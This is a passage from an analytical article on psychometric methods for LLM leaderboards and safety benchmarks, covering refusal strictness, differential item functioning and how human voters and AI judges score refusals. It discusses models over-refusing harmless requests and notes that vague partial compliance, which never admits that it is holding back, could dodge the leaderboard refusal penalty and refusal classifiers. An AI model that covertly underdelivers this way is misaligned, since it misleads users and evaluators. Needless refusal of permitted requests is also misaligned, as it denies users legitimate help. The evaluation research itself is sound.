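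That result doesn't rule out second traits, because those models had no information about the prompts and an average over all votes can hide an effect in a rare category. Suppose a category with 3% of the votes shifts the gap between two typical models by 40 Elo points. Predicting this shift perfectly gains about 6.6 millinats per vote in the category, but only 0.2 per vote overall. The analyst should therefore score the predictions on the category's own votes. With about 1,200 of these votes held out from the fit, a gain of 6.6 millinats per vote would be twice its standard error.

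Holding out votes is very important when groups are small. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted 388 rankings to groups of Arena votes, drawn from about 89,000 votes on 52 models. Rankings for individual tasks, such as mathematics or creative writing, predicted votes on those tasks little better than the overall ranking did, while rankings for individual languages predicted votes in those languages far better and showed much larger gaps between the models.

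The result for tasks is a useful caution. Splitting votes by an obvious label need not uncover anything, even with the advantage of testing each ranking on the votes used to fit it. (A good average can still hide reversals between particular models, like those that Avelar Menendez and colleagues found for Grok-4.)

The full result for languages is harder to believe. The researchers kept every group with at least 50 votes, and a ranking of 52 models has 51 free numbers, so it can match 50 votes almost perfectly regardless of what the voters preferred. Random groups of votes gave much smaller gaps, but that is evidence against overfitting only if the random groups had as few votes as the language groups. Speakers of different languages may well prefer different models, and a test on held-out votes would show how much their preferences differ.

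### Working with one vote per prompt

Thousands of pupils answer each question on a school test, so an analyst can estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination. But most prompts on Arena get only one vote between one pair of models, which is too little data for a useful estimate of discrimination. The best-fitting value is infinity if the stronger model wins that vote and minus infinity if the weaker one does.

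Even far more data can be too little to estimate discrimination reliably. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had responses from up to 192 models to each question. To check their estimates, they divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and fitted them again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme values toward typical ones raised this to 68%.

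One way around the problem is to pool prompts by category, as the formulas above do. A category's a_c and d_c are then estimated from hundreds or thousands of votes, but all its prompts are treated as alike. Bakshi and colleagues pooled prompts into 20 topics, which an algorithm formed from the prompts' wording, and used a penalty to keep each model's topic adjustments small where there were few votes.

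They also found evidence that models have real strengths and weaknesses by topic. For each model, they calculated how far its results in each topic departed from what its overall score predicted. The correlation of these departures across topics was 0.34 higher for two versions of the same model than for two unrelated models, and 0.15 higher for different models from the same company. If the departures were pure noise, related models would be no more alike than unrelated ones. An analyst could apply the same test to refusals, since models from one developer probably share much of their refusal policy.

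The other approach is to run a fixed set of prompts on every model. Land and Bikel did this with 114 models and 20,986 benchmark questions, of which some required picking the best of several answers and others tested facts. They estimated the questions' properties from all the models together, then calculated each model's ability separately on each subset of questions. The six reward models (models trained to score answers for quality) did better than their own average on the preference questions and worse on the factual ones. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. A single average would have understated these models' ability on preference questions and overstated it on factual ones.

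For a leaderboard, most of the work is in the judging. Comparing all 53 models with each other on 200 prompts would take 275,600 votes, while comparing each model's answer with one fixed reference answer per prompt takes about 10,600. Counting a win over the reference as a pass and a loss as a fail also lets the two-parameter model apply directly, with the quality of the reference answer setting each prompt's difficulty. The drawback is that the votes no longer come from people who wanted an answer to their own question.

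### What eight safety benchmarks measure

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used fixed prompts in the largest study of this kind on safety, published in August 2026. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Five consist of harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse. On a sixth, OR-Bench-Hard, a model scores by answering harmless requests that look harmful. The other two cover truthfulness and health questions where the harm depends on the context.

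The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis to find a small number of underlying traits that could produce the correlations between these estimates. This part used the 134 AI models with a valid score on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

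The researchers call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so they measure nearly the same thing. Both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests also tend to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. These real data show the same downward slope as the scatter plot. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels much of what they share. When the researchers tried to recover the models' order on that average from 25 well-chosen questions, the correlation was 0.79. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised it to 0.96.

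The second factor, truthfulness, is nearly independent of refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, but individual benchmarks for the two can still correlate. AHB, another set of harmful requests, correlates at −0.56 with the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA. A benchmark's label is also an unreliable guide to which factor it measures. Do-Not-Answer was designed as a refusal benchmark but was grouped with TruthfulQA.

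The third factor, contextual harm, is less certain. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness and depends on AdvBench and the health benchmark. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that detect refusals by searching for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. In a separate fit to the individual questions, log-likelihood on models left out of the fitting rose by 14,718 with a second trait, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. Two traits scored best on one common criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

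The 134 models are also not independent of one another. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 36 of the original 192, and if models in the same family share a refusal policy, the correlations are less certain than they would be with 134 independent models.

For a preference ranking, this is good evidence that φ could exist. Models differ consistently in how strictly they refuse, the difference carries over from one set of prompts to another, and it isn't a by-product of truthfulness. But the study's scores come from rules about what a safe response is, not from votes, so they contain no information about d_c, the weight that voters give to the trait. The study also didn't measure general helpfulness, so φ might still be closely related to θ. The 47% is a share of the variation across eight benchmarks built to test safety, so it can't be converted into a share of Arena's votes or a number of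 Elo points.

The negative correlation suggests how to design a test on votes. Refusal-triggering prompts include both seriously harmful requests and harmless ones that look bad. A strict model will decline more of both, but voters may react differently to the two kinds of refusal. If they punished refusals of harmless requests and rewarded refusals of harmful ones, d_c would have opposite signs in the two groups. A single refusal category would average the two effects and might show almost nothing, just as the three benchmark scores partly cancelled. It is safer to fit the two groups separately and merge them only if the results agree.

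### Latent skills and Arena scores

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared underlying traits with Arena scores. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarizing news, answering medical questions and solving mathematics problems, and used factor analysis to reduce the results to eight "skills". They then correlated each skill with the Arena rankings of the 13 models that had Arena scores.

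| Skill | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 |
| Long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Instruction following | 0.25 |
| Precision and fidelity | 0.12 |
| Entailment and bias | −0.81 |

Two models had almost the same Arena score, 1322 and 1316, but very different skills. This is expected under the two-trait formula, because a pooled score adds up several traits, with weights that depend on the prompts and the voters, and different combinations can give the same total.

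Maimon and colleagues conclude that Arena voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall and undervalue precision and deep reasoning. Thirteen models are too few to support such a specific conclusion. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.39 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, and even the gap between 0.70 and 0.12 could be due to chance. The average of the eight skills correlated with Arena at 0.73, lower than the 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores.

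The −0.81 is too large to dismiss as noise. The researchers suggest that models strong in this skill give cautious, rigid answers that voters find unhelpful, which would matter for refusals. But the tasks used to measure the skill test whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an answer relies on a stereotype. The models strongest in the skill were Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, which are small and old. A simpler explanation is that some weak models happened to do well on these tasks and voters disliked them for being weak. The social and ethical judgment skill doesn't measure refusals either. Its strongest link is to a task about spotting toxic comments, and that link is modest (0.38, where 1 would be perfect).

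Combining data from the two studies would give a better test, which neither study included. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated refusal strictness for 134 models, many of which have also been on Arena. If strictness predicts how far each model falls below the line on refusal-triggering prompts, but not on a random sample of other prompts with the same number of votes, that would identify the second trait as refusal strictness.

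## Testing whether equally strong models are treated differently

In differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, the method illustrated earlier with the egg question, the analyst labels each AI model, for example by its developer or by whether it refuses often, and tests whether the label helps predict results among models of equal ability. This doesn't require estimating a second trait.

### Comparing like with like

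A DIF test has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results.
2. Build a matching score from questions that are above suspicion.
3. Sort the test-takers into bands by matching score, and compare the groups only within each band.
4. Check how large the difference is, as well as whether chance could explain it.
5. Remove any flagged questions from the matching score, recalculate it and test again, until the list of flagged questions stops changing.

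Choosing the model groups before looking at the votes prevents a circular result. An analyst who defines the cautious group as the models that lost the most votes on refusals will find differential item functioning (DIF) even in random noise. It is safer to group models by their refusal rates on a separate set of prompts.

The bands are needed because groups can differ in ability. Suppose permissive and cautious models have the same pass rates on a question, 25% in the low band, 50% in the middle band and 75% in the high band. The 30 permissive models are mostly strong (4 low, 6 middle, 20 high) and the 30 cautious ones are mostly weak (20 low, 6 middle, 4 high). Then 19 permissive models and 11 cautious ones pass, although the question is equally hard for both groups within each band. Psychometricians call this difference in overall pass rates *impact*. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure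 to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, stress that analysts should not mistake it for bias.

The matching score is the hardest part to get right. Shealy and Stout's method assumes that some of the questions measure only the ability being tested, and they concede that finding those questions takes expert opinion or evidence from outside the test. Without such questions, DIF analysis can only detect questions that differ from the rest. If every question lowered cautious models' ratings by 50 Elo points, their matching scores would also fall by 50 points, and the analysis would flag none of the questions.

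Noise in the matching score can also make models of different strength look equal. Suppose permissive models average +40 points and cautious ones −40, and 80% of the variation in scores within each group is real. Among models that score 0, the permissive ones probably had bad luck and the cautious ones good luck. Their true strengths average +8 and −8, so the permissive models will tend to do better on every question. This 16-point gap would be less than 1 point if 99% of the variation were real. Shealy and Stout correct for the problem directly. Analysts using the older Mantel–Haenszel method get a similar correction by including the question being tested in its own matching score.

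### A Mantel–Haenszel example

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the comparisons from all the bands into one odds ratio. For example, 60 models answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A model passes if its answer is correct and useful. The models are divided into three bands, each with ten permissive and ten cautious models.

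| Ability band | Permissive models that pass | Cautious models that pass | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.7 |
| Middle | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3.5 |
| High | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3.9 |

In each band, let A and B be the numbers of permissive models that pass and fail, C and D the same for cautious models, and N the total. The common odds ratio is

sum of (A × D / N) ÷ sum of (B × C / N) = (1.60 + 2.10 + 1.35) ÷ (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.35) ≈ 3.3

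A permissive model's odds of passing are therefore about 3.3 times those of an equally able cautious model. The difference is 1.18 in log-odds, or 205 Elo points, which would be a very large gap on a leaderboard.

To test whether chance could produce it, the analyst compares the number of permissive passes with the number expected if the label made no difference. The bands have 6, 11 and 16 passes in total, and permissive models should get half of them, or 16.5. They actually got 20. The variance of this number is 10 × 10 × passes × fails / (20² × 19) in each band, which adds up to 3.25. The test statistic, with the usual continuity correction of 0.5, is

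(|20 − 16.5| − 0.5)² / 3.25 ≈ 2.8

The test statistic is below the 5% cutoff of 3.84. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1 to 11, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. With twice as many models and the same pass rates, the statistic would be 6.7, which is above the cutoff. Many leaderboard studies have fewer than sixty models, and an analyst who tests hundreds of questions, rather than one as here, needs a stricter cutoff.

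With enough data, it is also possible to mistake a trivial difference for an important one. An odds ratio of 1.05, or about 8 Elo points, can be statistically significant but too small to matter unless the models are nearly tied.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is *uniform* when one group has a similar advantage at every level of ability, as in the table. When the advantage changes with ability, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the Mantel–Haenszel method can miss it completely. Suppose permissive models pass 4, 5 and 6 times in the three bands, and cautious models pass 2, 5 and 8 times. Permissive models do better in the low band and worse in the high band, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

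Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

log-odds of passing = α + β × θ + γ × G + δ × (θ × G)

Here θ is the model's ability, with the average set to zero, and G is 1 for cautious models and 0 for permissive ones. If γ differs from zero, a cautious model of average ability does better or worse than an equally able permissive one. If δ differs from zero, that difference changes with ability. The analyst can fit the regression with and without the last two terms and apply the likelihood-ratio test described earlier.

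The regression also avoids a weakness of wide bands. Two models in the "high" band can differ a lot in ability, and if the permissive ones tend to be near the top of the band, some of their advantage comes from greater ability. But with only a few dozen models, the regression can produce extreme estimates, for example when every model in one group passes. Analysts then add a penalty to limit them.

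### Applying the test to votes

On a leaderboard, a category of prompts replaces the question, a won vote replaces a pass, and a model's strength on all other prompts is the matching score.

The simplest test uses only votes between a cautious model and a permissive one that are about equally strong on other prompts. Each side should win about half of these votes in any category. If the cautious models win only 140 of 400 such votes on refusal-triggering prompts, they are about 108 Elo points (±36) weaker there than their strength elsewhere predicts.

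Most votes are between unequal models, and a regression can use those too:

log-odds that i beats j = a × (s_i − s_j) + γ × (G_i − G_j)

The strengths s come from the other prompts. The last term is zero when both models are in the same group, so votes between such models help to estimate only a, the factor by which the category multiplies every gap in strength. This is the two-trait model from the previous section, with a known label replacing the estimated second trait. If the earlier models A and B were typical of cautious and permissive models, and a were 1, γ would be −276 Elo points.

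Leaving out the scaling factor *a* would create false DIF. Suppose the cautious models are on average 40 points stronger than the permissive ones, and trivial prompts shrink every gap to a quarter. The cautious models would lead by only 10 points on those prompts. A test based on the full 40-point gap would show a 30-point penalty for caution on prompts that no model refuses.

Testing a whole category at once is partly a necessity, because most Arena prompts get a single vote. It also lets many small effects add up, an advantage Shealy and Stout emphasize. If each of 20 questions lowers one group's chance of answering correctly by 3 percentage points, testing each question separately will probably find nothing, while a test of all 20 together has to detect a loss of 0.6 correct answers per test-taker. Their procedure, SIBTEST, compares the groups' average scores on a suspected set of questions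 at each value of the matching score, then averages the differences. The drawback is that effects in opposite directions cancel.

A label can also reflect traits the analyst didn't mean to measure. For example, cautious models might come from developers whose models write shorter answers, which voters might dislike. A useful check is to run the same regression on an ordinary category, such as recipes, with about as many votes. If γ is just as large there, the label probably reflects something other than refusals.

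A search of the main computer science preprint archive found no DIF analysis of arena votes. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the evidence on DIF among AI models comes from benchmarks.

### Why a second trait produces DIF

*Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) restates an explanation that Kok, Ackerman, Shealy and Stout, and others put forward between 1988 and 1993. DIF arises when a question draws on a second trait and groups matched on the first trait differ on the second. For example, the egg question shows DIF against newcomers only if they know fewer of the words than natives who are equally good at arithmetic.

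The size of the DIF is roughly the weight of the second trait in the category (d_c in the previous section) multiplied by the gap in that trait between matched groups. If either is zero, there is no DIF. Cautious models could therefore differ greatly from permissive ones in how they handle dangerous requests and still show no DIF on poetry, if that trait has no weight there.

The gap that counts is the one between *matched* models, which can differ from the gap between the groups' averages. If the second trait rises with the first at the same rate b in both groups, Ackerman and Ma's formula reduces to

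gap at equal ability = difference in average second trait − b × difference in average ability

Suppose two developers' models are, on average, equally willing to answer sensitive requests, but the first developer's are 100 points stronger. Suppose also that within each developer's models, willingness rises by 0.3 points for every point of strength. At equal strength, the first developer's models are therefore 30 points less willing than the second's, and a DIF test could flag them. If this rate, b, differs between the developers, the gap changes with strength and the DIF is non-uniform.

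A DIF flag does not prove bias. Shealy and Stout (1993), in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*, propose distinguishing the two. DIF only requires that comparable groups get different results. To call it bias, an analyst must also argue that the score should not reflect the second trait, which on a leaderboard means deciding what the ranking should measure.

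If the second trait does belong in the score, matching on one number is a mistake. Mazor (1993), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Conditioning on Two Ability Estimates*, warns that when a test measures two abilities and groups differ on them, matching on the total score can make real differences in ability look like DIF. The remedy is to match on both abilities, which for AI models could mean helpfulness and refusal rate. Any difference that remained would need another explanation. Ackerman and Ma point out that groups with identical abilities can still show DIF if they approach a problem differently. For example, two developers' models might refuse equally often, but one developer's models explain why and offer an alternative, while the other's decline in a single sentence.

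### An audit of HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough application of these ideas to refusals. It examines HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages several safety benchmarks. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to study. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

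The data cover 81 models and 398 prompts. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded every response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks. Of the prompts, 199 "standard" ones ask directly for something harmful, 99 "contextual" ones place such a request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues first asked whether one trait could explain the responses. They fitted various IRT models to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest, doing this five times with different splits.

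| Model fitted to the responses | Log loss on held-out responses |
|---|---|
| One trait, same discrimination for all prompts | 0.330 |
| One trait, separate discriminations | 0.470 |
| One trait, separate discriminations and a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 |
| Three traits, one for each type of prompt | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 |

Lower values are better, and three traits beat the best one-trait model in all five splits. The model that scored 0.470 has separate discriminations and includes the simpler model above it as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The researchers' information criteria imply that it fitted worse, so the software evidently failed to find a good solution. The fair comparisons are 0.322 with 0.258, or 0.330 with 0.263 when all discriminations are equal, and both clearly favour three traits.

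Much of this seems to come from the copyright prompts. The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright prompts mostly test memory. A model that never memorized a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, so it may pass without really refusing. Without the copyright prompts, separating standard from contextual still reduced the loss, from 0.293 to 0.278. This gain is much smaller and less certain, because the comparison uses the one-trait formula that went wrong on the full set.

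The audit also tested whether equally able models from different developers get the same results. It compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The main analysis used the Mantel–Haenszel method with three ability bands, and a logistic regression served as a check. To set the cutoff, the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and recorded the most extreme prompt in each. They flagged a real prompt only if it was more extreme than 95% of these simulated prompts.

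| Matching score | OpenAI against Anthropic, Mantel–Haenszel | OpenAI against Anthropic, logistic | Closed against open, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all prompts | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Separate scores for the three types | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate scores for the seven kinds of harm | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The two comparisons show that DIF has little to do with differences in average scores. Thirteen prompts reached the DIF cutoff when OpenAI's models were compared with Anthropic's, even though their pass rates were almost the same (0.866 and 0.889). No prompt reached it in the comparison of closed and open models, which had very different pass rates (0.776 and 0.507).

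No prompt passed the strict cutoff, but there may well be many small differences between closed and open models. At an ordinary 5% cutoff for each prompt, chance alone should flag about 20 of the 398 prompts. The closed–open comparison flagged 41, and matching within types only reduced this to 37.

The drop from 13 flags to 1 fits the idea that the single score mixes several traits. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic models could reach the same total through different combinations of refusing and not remembering lyrics. A poor matching score could also have contributed, if the ability estimates came from the one-trait fit that went wrong.

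Stewart and colleagues caution that narrower matching can hide real differences. If one developer's models refused every kind of hacking request more often, they would get higher scores for hacking, and the audit would match them with the other developer's most cautious models. The DIF results would then not show the difference. The same would happen on a leaderboard if an analyst matched models by their strength on refusal-triggering prompts and then looked for DIF on those prompts, so the matching score cannot be based on them.

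### What DIF does to close rankings

A flagged question matters to a leaderboard only if it changes the ranking. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested for such changes on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, each with 1,823 to 5,000 models. They grouped the models into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. For every question, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than its ability predicted (the question's DIF), and repeated the estimate over three rounds of removing suspect questions. Then they ranked the models again on the half of the questions with the least DIF, weighted to keep the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

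The overall rankings hardly changed when the researchers kept only the low-DIF half of the questions. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within 1 percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers kept a random half instead. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the low-DIF half caused no more swaps than a random half. The equivalent check for votes, described earlier, compares deleting a category with deleting the same number of votes at random.

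Differences between families don't explain all of the extra swaps, because close pairs from the same family also swapped about 10 percentage points more often than they did with random halves. Another way of adjusting for ability gave generally smaller effects, 7.5 to 23.1 extra percentage points instead of 16.9 to 28.6. No family gained on every benchmark, so the method did not reveal a consistently favoured family.

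Zheng and Yang also looked for what the high-DIF questions had in common. Two language models labelled 250 of them, and 250 similar questions with little DIF, for features such as spatial or temporal reasoning. No feature reliably distinguished the two sets, although the DIF reappeared to a moderate degree when they repeated the estimates on models from different uploaders. Refusals would be an unusually easy case because the analyst starts with an explanation and tests it.

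The groups in a DIF test can also be versions of the test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that an average of 48.3% of the tested mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili general knowledge, the figure was 69%. These percentages exclude the most stable quarter of the questions, which served as the matching set, so the share among all the mathematics questions is nearer 36%. That is still large enough to suggest that a refusal category should not pool languages without checking for such differences, because translating a request may change how dangerous it sounds.

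### Few models, many of them related

In school testing, each group may contain thousands of pupils with no connection to one another. The HarmBench audit had only 11 Anthropic models, an average of fewer than four per ability band, and included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. The simulated datasets treat such models as independent once ability is known. If the models actually share quirks, the test counts the same quirk several times and flags too many prompts. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their count of 13 flagged prompts.

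A leaderboard has far more votes than models, which can make its results look more certain than they are. If 3% of the 135,634 votes that Jung and colleagues studied were on refusal-triggering prompts, and half of those votes were between a cautious and a permissive model, the estimate of γ would have a margin of error of about 15 Elo points. That margin applies only to the models in the data, and a conclusion about cautious models in general must also account for how much models within each group differ. If their shifts on refusal-triggering prompts have a standard deviation of 60 points, the margin with ten models per group is about 55 points, and collecting more votes on the same models would not reduce it.

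The test is weaker when several models come from the same developer. Suppose the ten cautious models come from three developers, the ten permissive ones come from three others, and each developer's models behave alike. There are 20 ways to divide six developers into two groups of three. Even if all three cautious developers did worse than all three permissive ones, a random division would produce that result one time in 20, so the p-value could never be below 5%. With four developers on each side, the minimum would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%.

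Using each model's measured refusal rate instead of a two-way label helps a little, because the analyst can include every model on the leaderboard and doesn't have to choose a cutoff for calling a model cautious. Comparing models from the same developer would help more. When a company releases a version that refuses less but shares most of the earlier version's style and training, a difference between the two versions' results on refusal-triggering prompts is easier to attribute to the refusals. A few such pairs, each from a different developer, would be stronger evidence than another 100,000 votes on the same models if their results all shifted in the same direction.

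## How voters and automated judges score refusals

Models differ consistently in how strictly they refuse, but this affects a preference ranking only if voters care about refusals. Arena voters penalize refusals heavily, at least for older models, though their reasons are harder to establish. AI judges score refusals differently from people.

### What a refusal costs in votes

Pasch began with 57,477 Arena votes and kept the 49,938 from single-prompt conversations, so that later attempts to get around a refusal couldn't influence the vote. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. Besides ethical and technical refusals, the classifier identifies "disclaimers", responses that mention a limit or concern but attempt the task anyway. It matched the hand labels on 88% of test responses.

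Pasch released the study in January 2025 and revised it in May 2025. These are the revised figures:

| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

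Some of these responses were compared with another refusal, which inflated their share of votes. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of votes, technical refusals won 13%, and ethical disclaimers won 27%, down from 38% when matchups against other refusals were included.

The Elo penalty for ethical refusals depends heavily on how the ranking treats ties. When ties are excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of votes, which puts them roughly 320 points behind their opponents. If each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, their win rate is 28.5% and the deficit is 160 points.

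Counting ties as half wins, ethical refusals scored 23 percentage points below ordinary answers. Their effect on a model's overall score is much smaller because they are rare. A model that refused 5 percentage points more often than an otherwise equal rival would lose about 1.2 percentage points of win rate, or 8 Elo points. On a leaderboard where neighbouring models are 3 Elo points apart, it would still drop two or three places.

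The raw averages probably understate the penalty. Pasch also ran a regression that adjusts for which two models were competing, whether the opponent refused, and the length of both responses. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. For technical refusals, the figures were 21 and 16. With the larger estimate, the same 5-point difference in refusal rates would mean a loss of about 12 Elo points.

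In a later regression on the same votes, Pasch did not adjust for which model wrote the response and found a smaller penalty of 32 points for ethical refusals. The penalty was probably smaller because the models that refused most were better than average when they did answer. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found a similar pattern in LMArena votes. Proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete with them on risky prompts. The penalty therefore affects some models more than others and can change their ranking.

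All the votes in Pasch's data date from before 2025. Current models word their refusals differently and may refuse different requests, so the size of the penalty could have changed a lot.

### Sensitive prompts and longer refusals

Pasch ran every refused prompt through OpenAI's content filter to see whether voters are more forgiving of refusals when a request is harmful. The filter left 70% of them unflagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for help with cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of votes and lost 55% when the prompt was unflagged, compared with 11% won and 43% lost when it was flagged.

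Pasch concludes that voters find a refusal more acceptable when the request is clearly inappropriate. That may be true, but the opposing model is also more likely to refuse such a request, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. The rise in ties from 38% to 45% fits this second explanation. Comparing only the votes in which the opposing model answered would help separate the two explanations.

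Pasch's breakdown by type of harm is less reliable. The results for sexual and violent prompts are identical in every column, and so are those for the two categories of illegal requests, which suggests a copying error.

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher win rate, while those one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt had a 1.6-point higher win rate. Pasch probably calculated the standard deviation over all responses, in which case a refusal would have to become very long to gain those 9 points. Length had no clear effect for technical refusals. These are only correlations, and a longer refusal may win because it contains something useful.

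### An experiment on refusal styles

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested wording more directly by controlling which response each participant saw. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for 3,840 ratings in total. Each exchange began with a neutral request and an assigned motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people with. The participant then saw a response in one of five styles:

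- a direct refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- an offer of related, safer information;
- partial compliance, which gives general information with no actionable detail and never says that it is declining;
- a full answer.

Participants rated the responses on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Full answers did best and direct refusals worst. Partial compliance was the most popular alternative to a full answer, and it lowered ratings on every positive measure by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The assigned motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended mostly on whether the response matched what the participant had expected.

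This is better evidence of the effect of style than votes are, because each style appeared with the same requests. It also suggests that a model could avoid much of the refusal penalty on leaderboards by giving a vague answer without admitting that it was holding back. A classifier that looks for refusals would probably miss such an answer.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because participants were playing a role and the requests looked harmless without the assigned motive. Someone who really wants instructions for a crime may care much more about getting the details.

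### When the judge is another AI model

Many evaluations replace human voters with a language model that reads both responses and picks the better one. In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch tested how this affects refusals by having GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of responses that the Arena visitors had judged. The last two columns of the table count each tie as half a win.

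| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Ethical refusals, overall score | Technical refusals, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o chose ethical refusals as winners nearly four times as often as people did, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. Counting ties as half wins reduces the gap from 23 percentage points to 12. Still, people scored ethical refusals lower than technical ones, while both AI judges scored them higher.

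Pasch's regressions show the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 points with human voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. For technical refusals, the drops were 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively. Pasch calls the AI judges' leniency toward ethical refusals a "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from safety training. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

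Both AI judges still preferred ordinary answers on average. Adding a typical mix of refusal-triggering prompts would therefore usually lower a cautious model in both the human-voted and AI-judged rankings, though less in the AI-judged one. The model would fall in the human-voted ranking and rise in the AI-judged one if people preferred answers to the added prompts and the AI judge preferred refusals.

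Some prompts probably do distort preference rankings. Zheng and colleagues tested five response styles on human participants and on six automated scorers, GPT-4o and five reward models. When the input included a malicious motive, several scorers ranked the direct refusal first, while participants still preferred full answers. The scorers also often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal style, although it was the refusal style participants liked best.

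In the two-model example, model A went from leading by 35 points to trailing by 14 when refusal-triggering prompts rose to a fifth of the total, because people gave it only 20% of the votes on those prompts. If an AI judge gave A 60% of its votes on them, A's lead would instead grow from 35 to 42 points with the same prompts and responses.

An AI judge can therefore agree well with people overall and still be a poor substitute for them on refusals. Anyone who uses one should separately compare its judgments with human votes on prompts that trigger refusals.

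Newer judges may have different biases. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), which tested responses to images and text, a Gemini 3 judge scored every model more favourably than human raters did. Without a reference answer, the study's AI judges caught only 24% to 34% of safety violations. This task differs from choosing between two responses, but the results show that an AI judge can also be too lenient toward unsafe answers.

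### Whether people continue after a refusal

A vote records which response someone preferred, but not whether a refusal made them stop using the chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this from chat logs. Because language models respond partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt.

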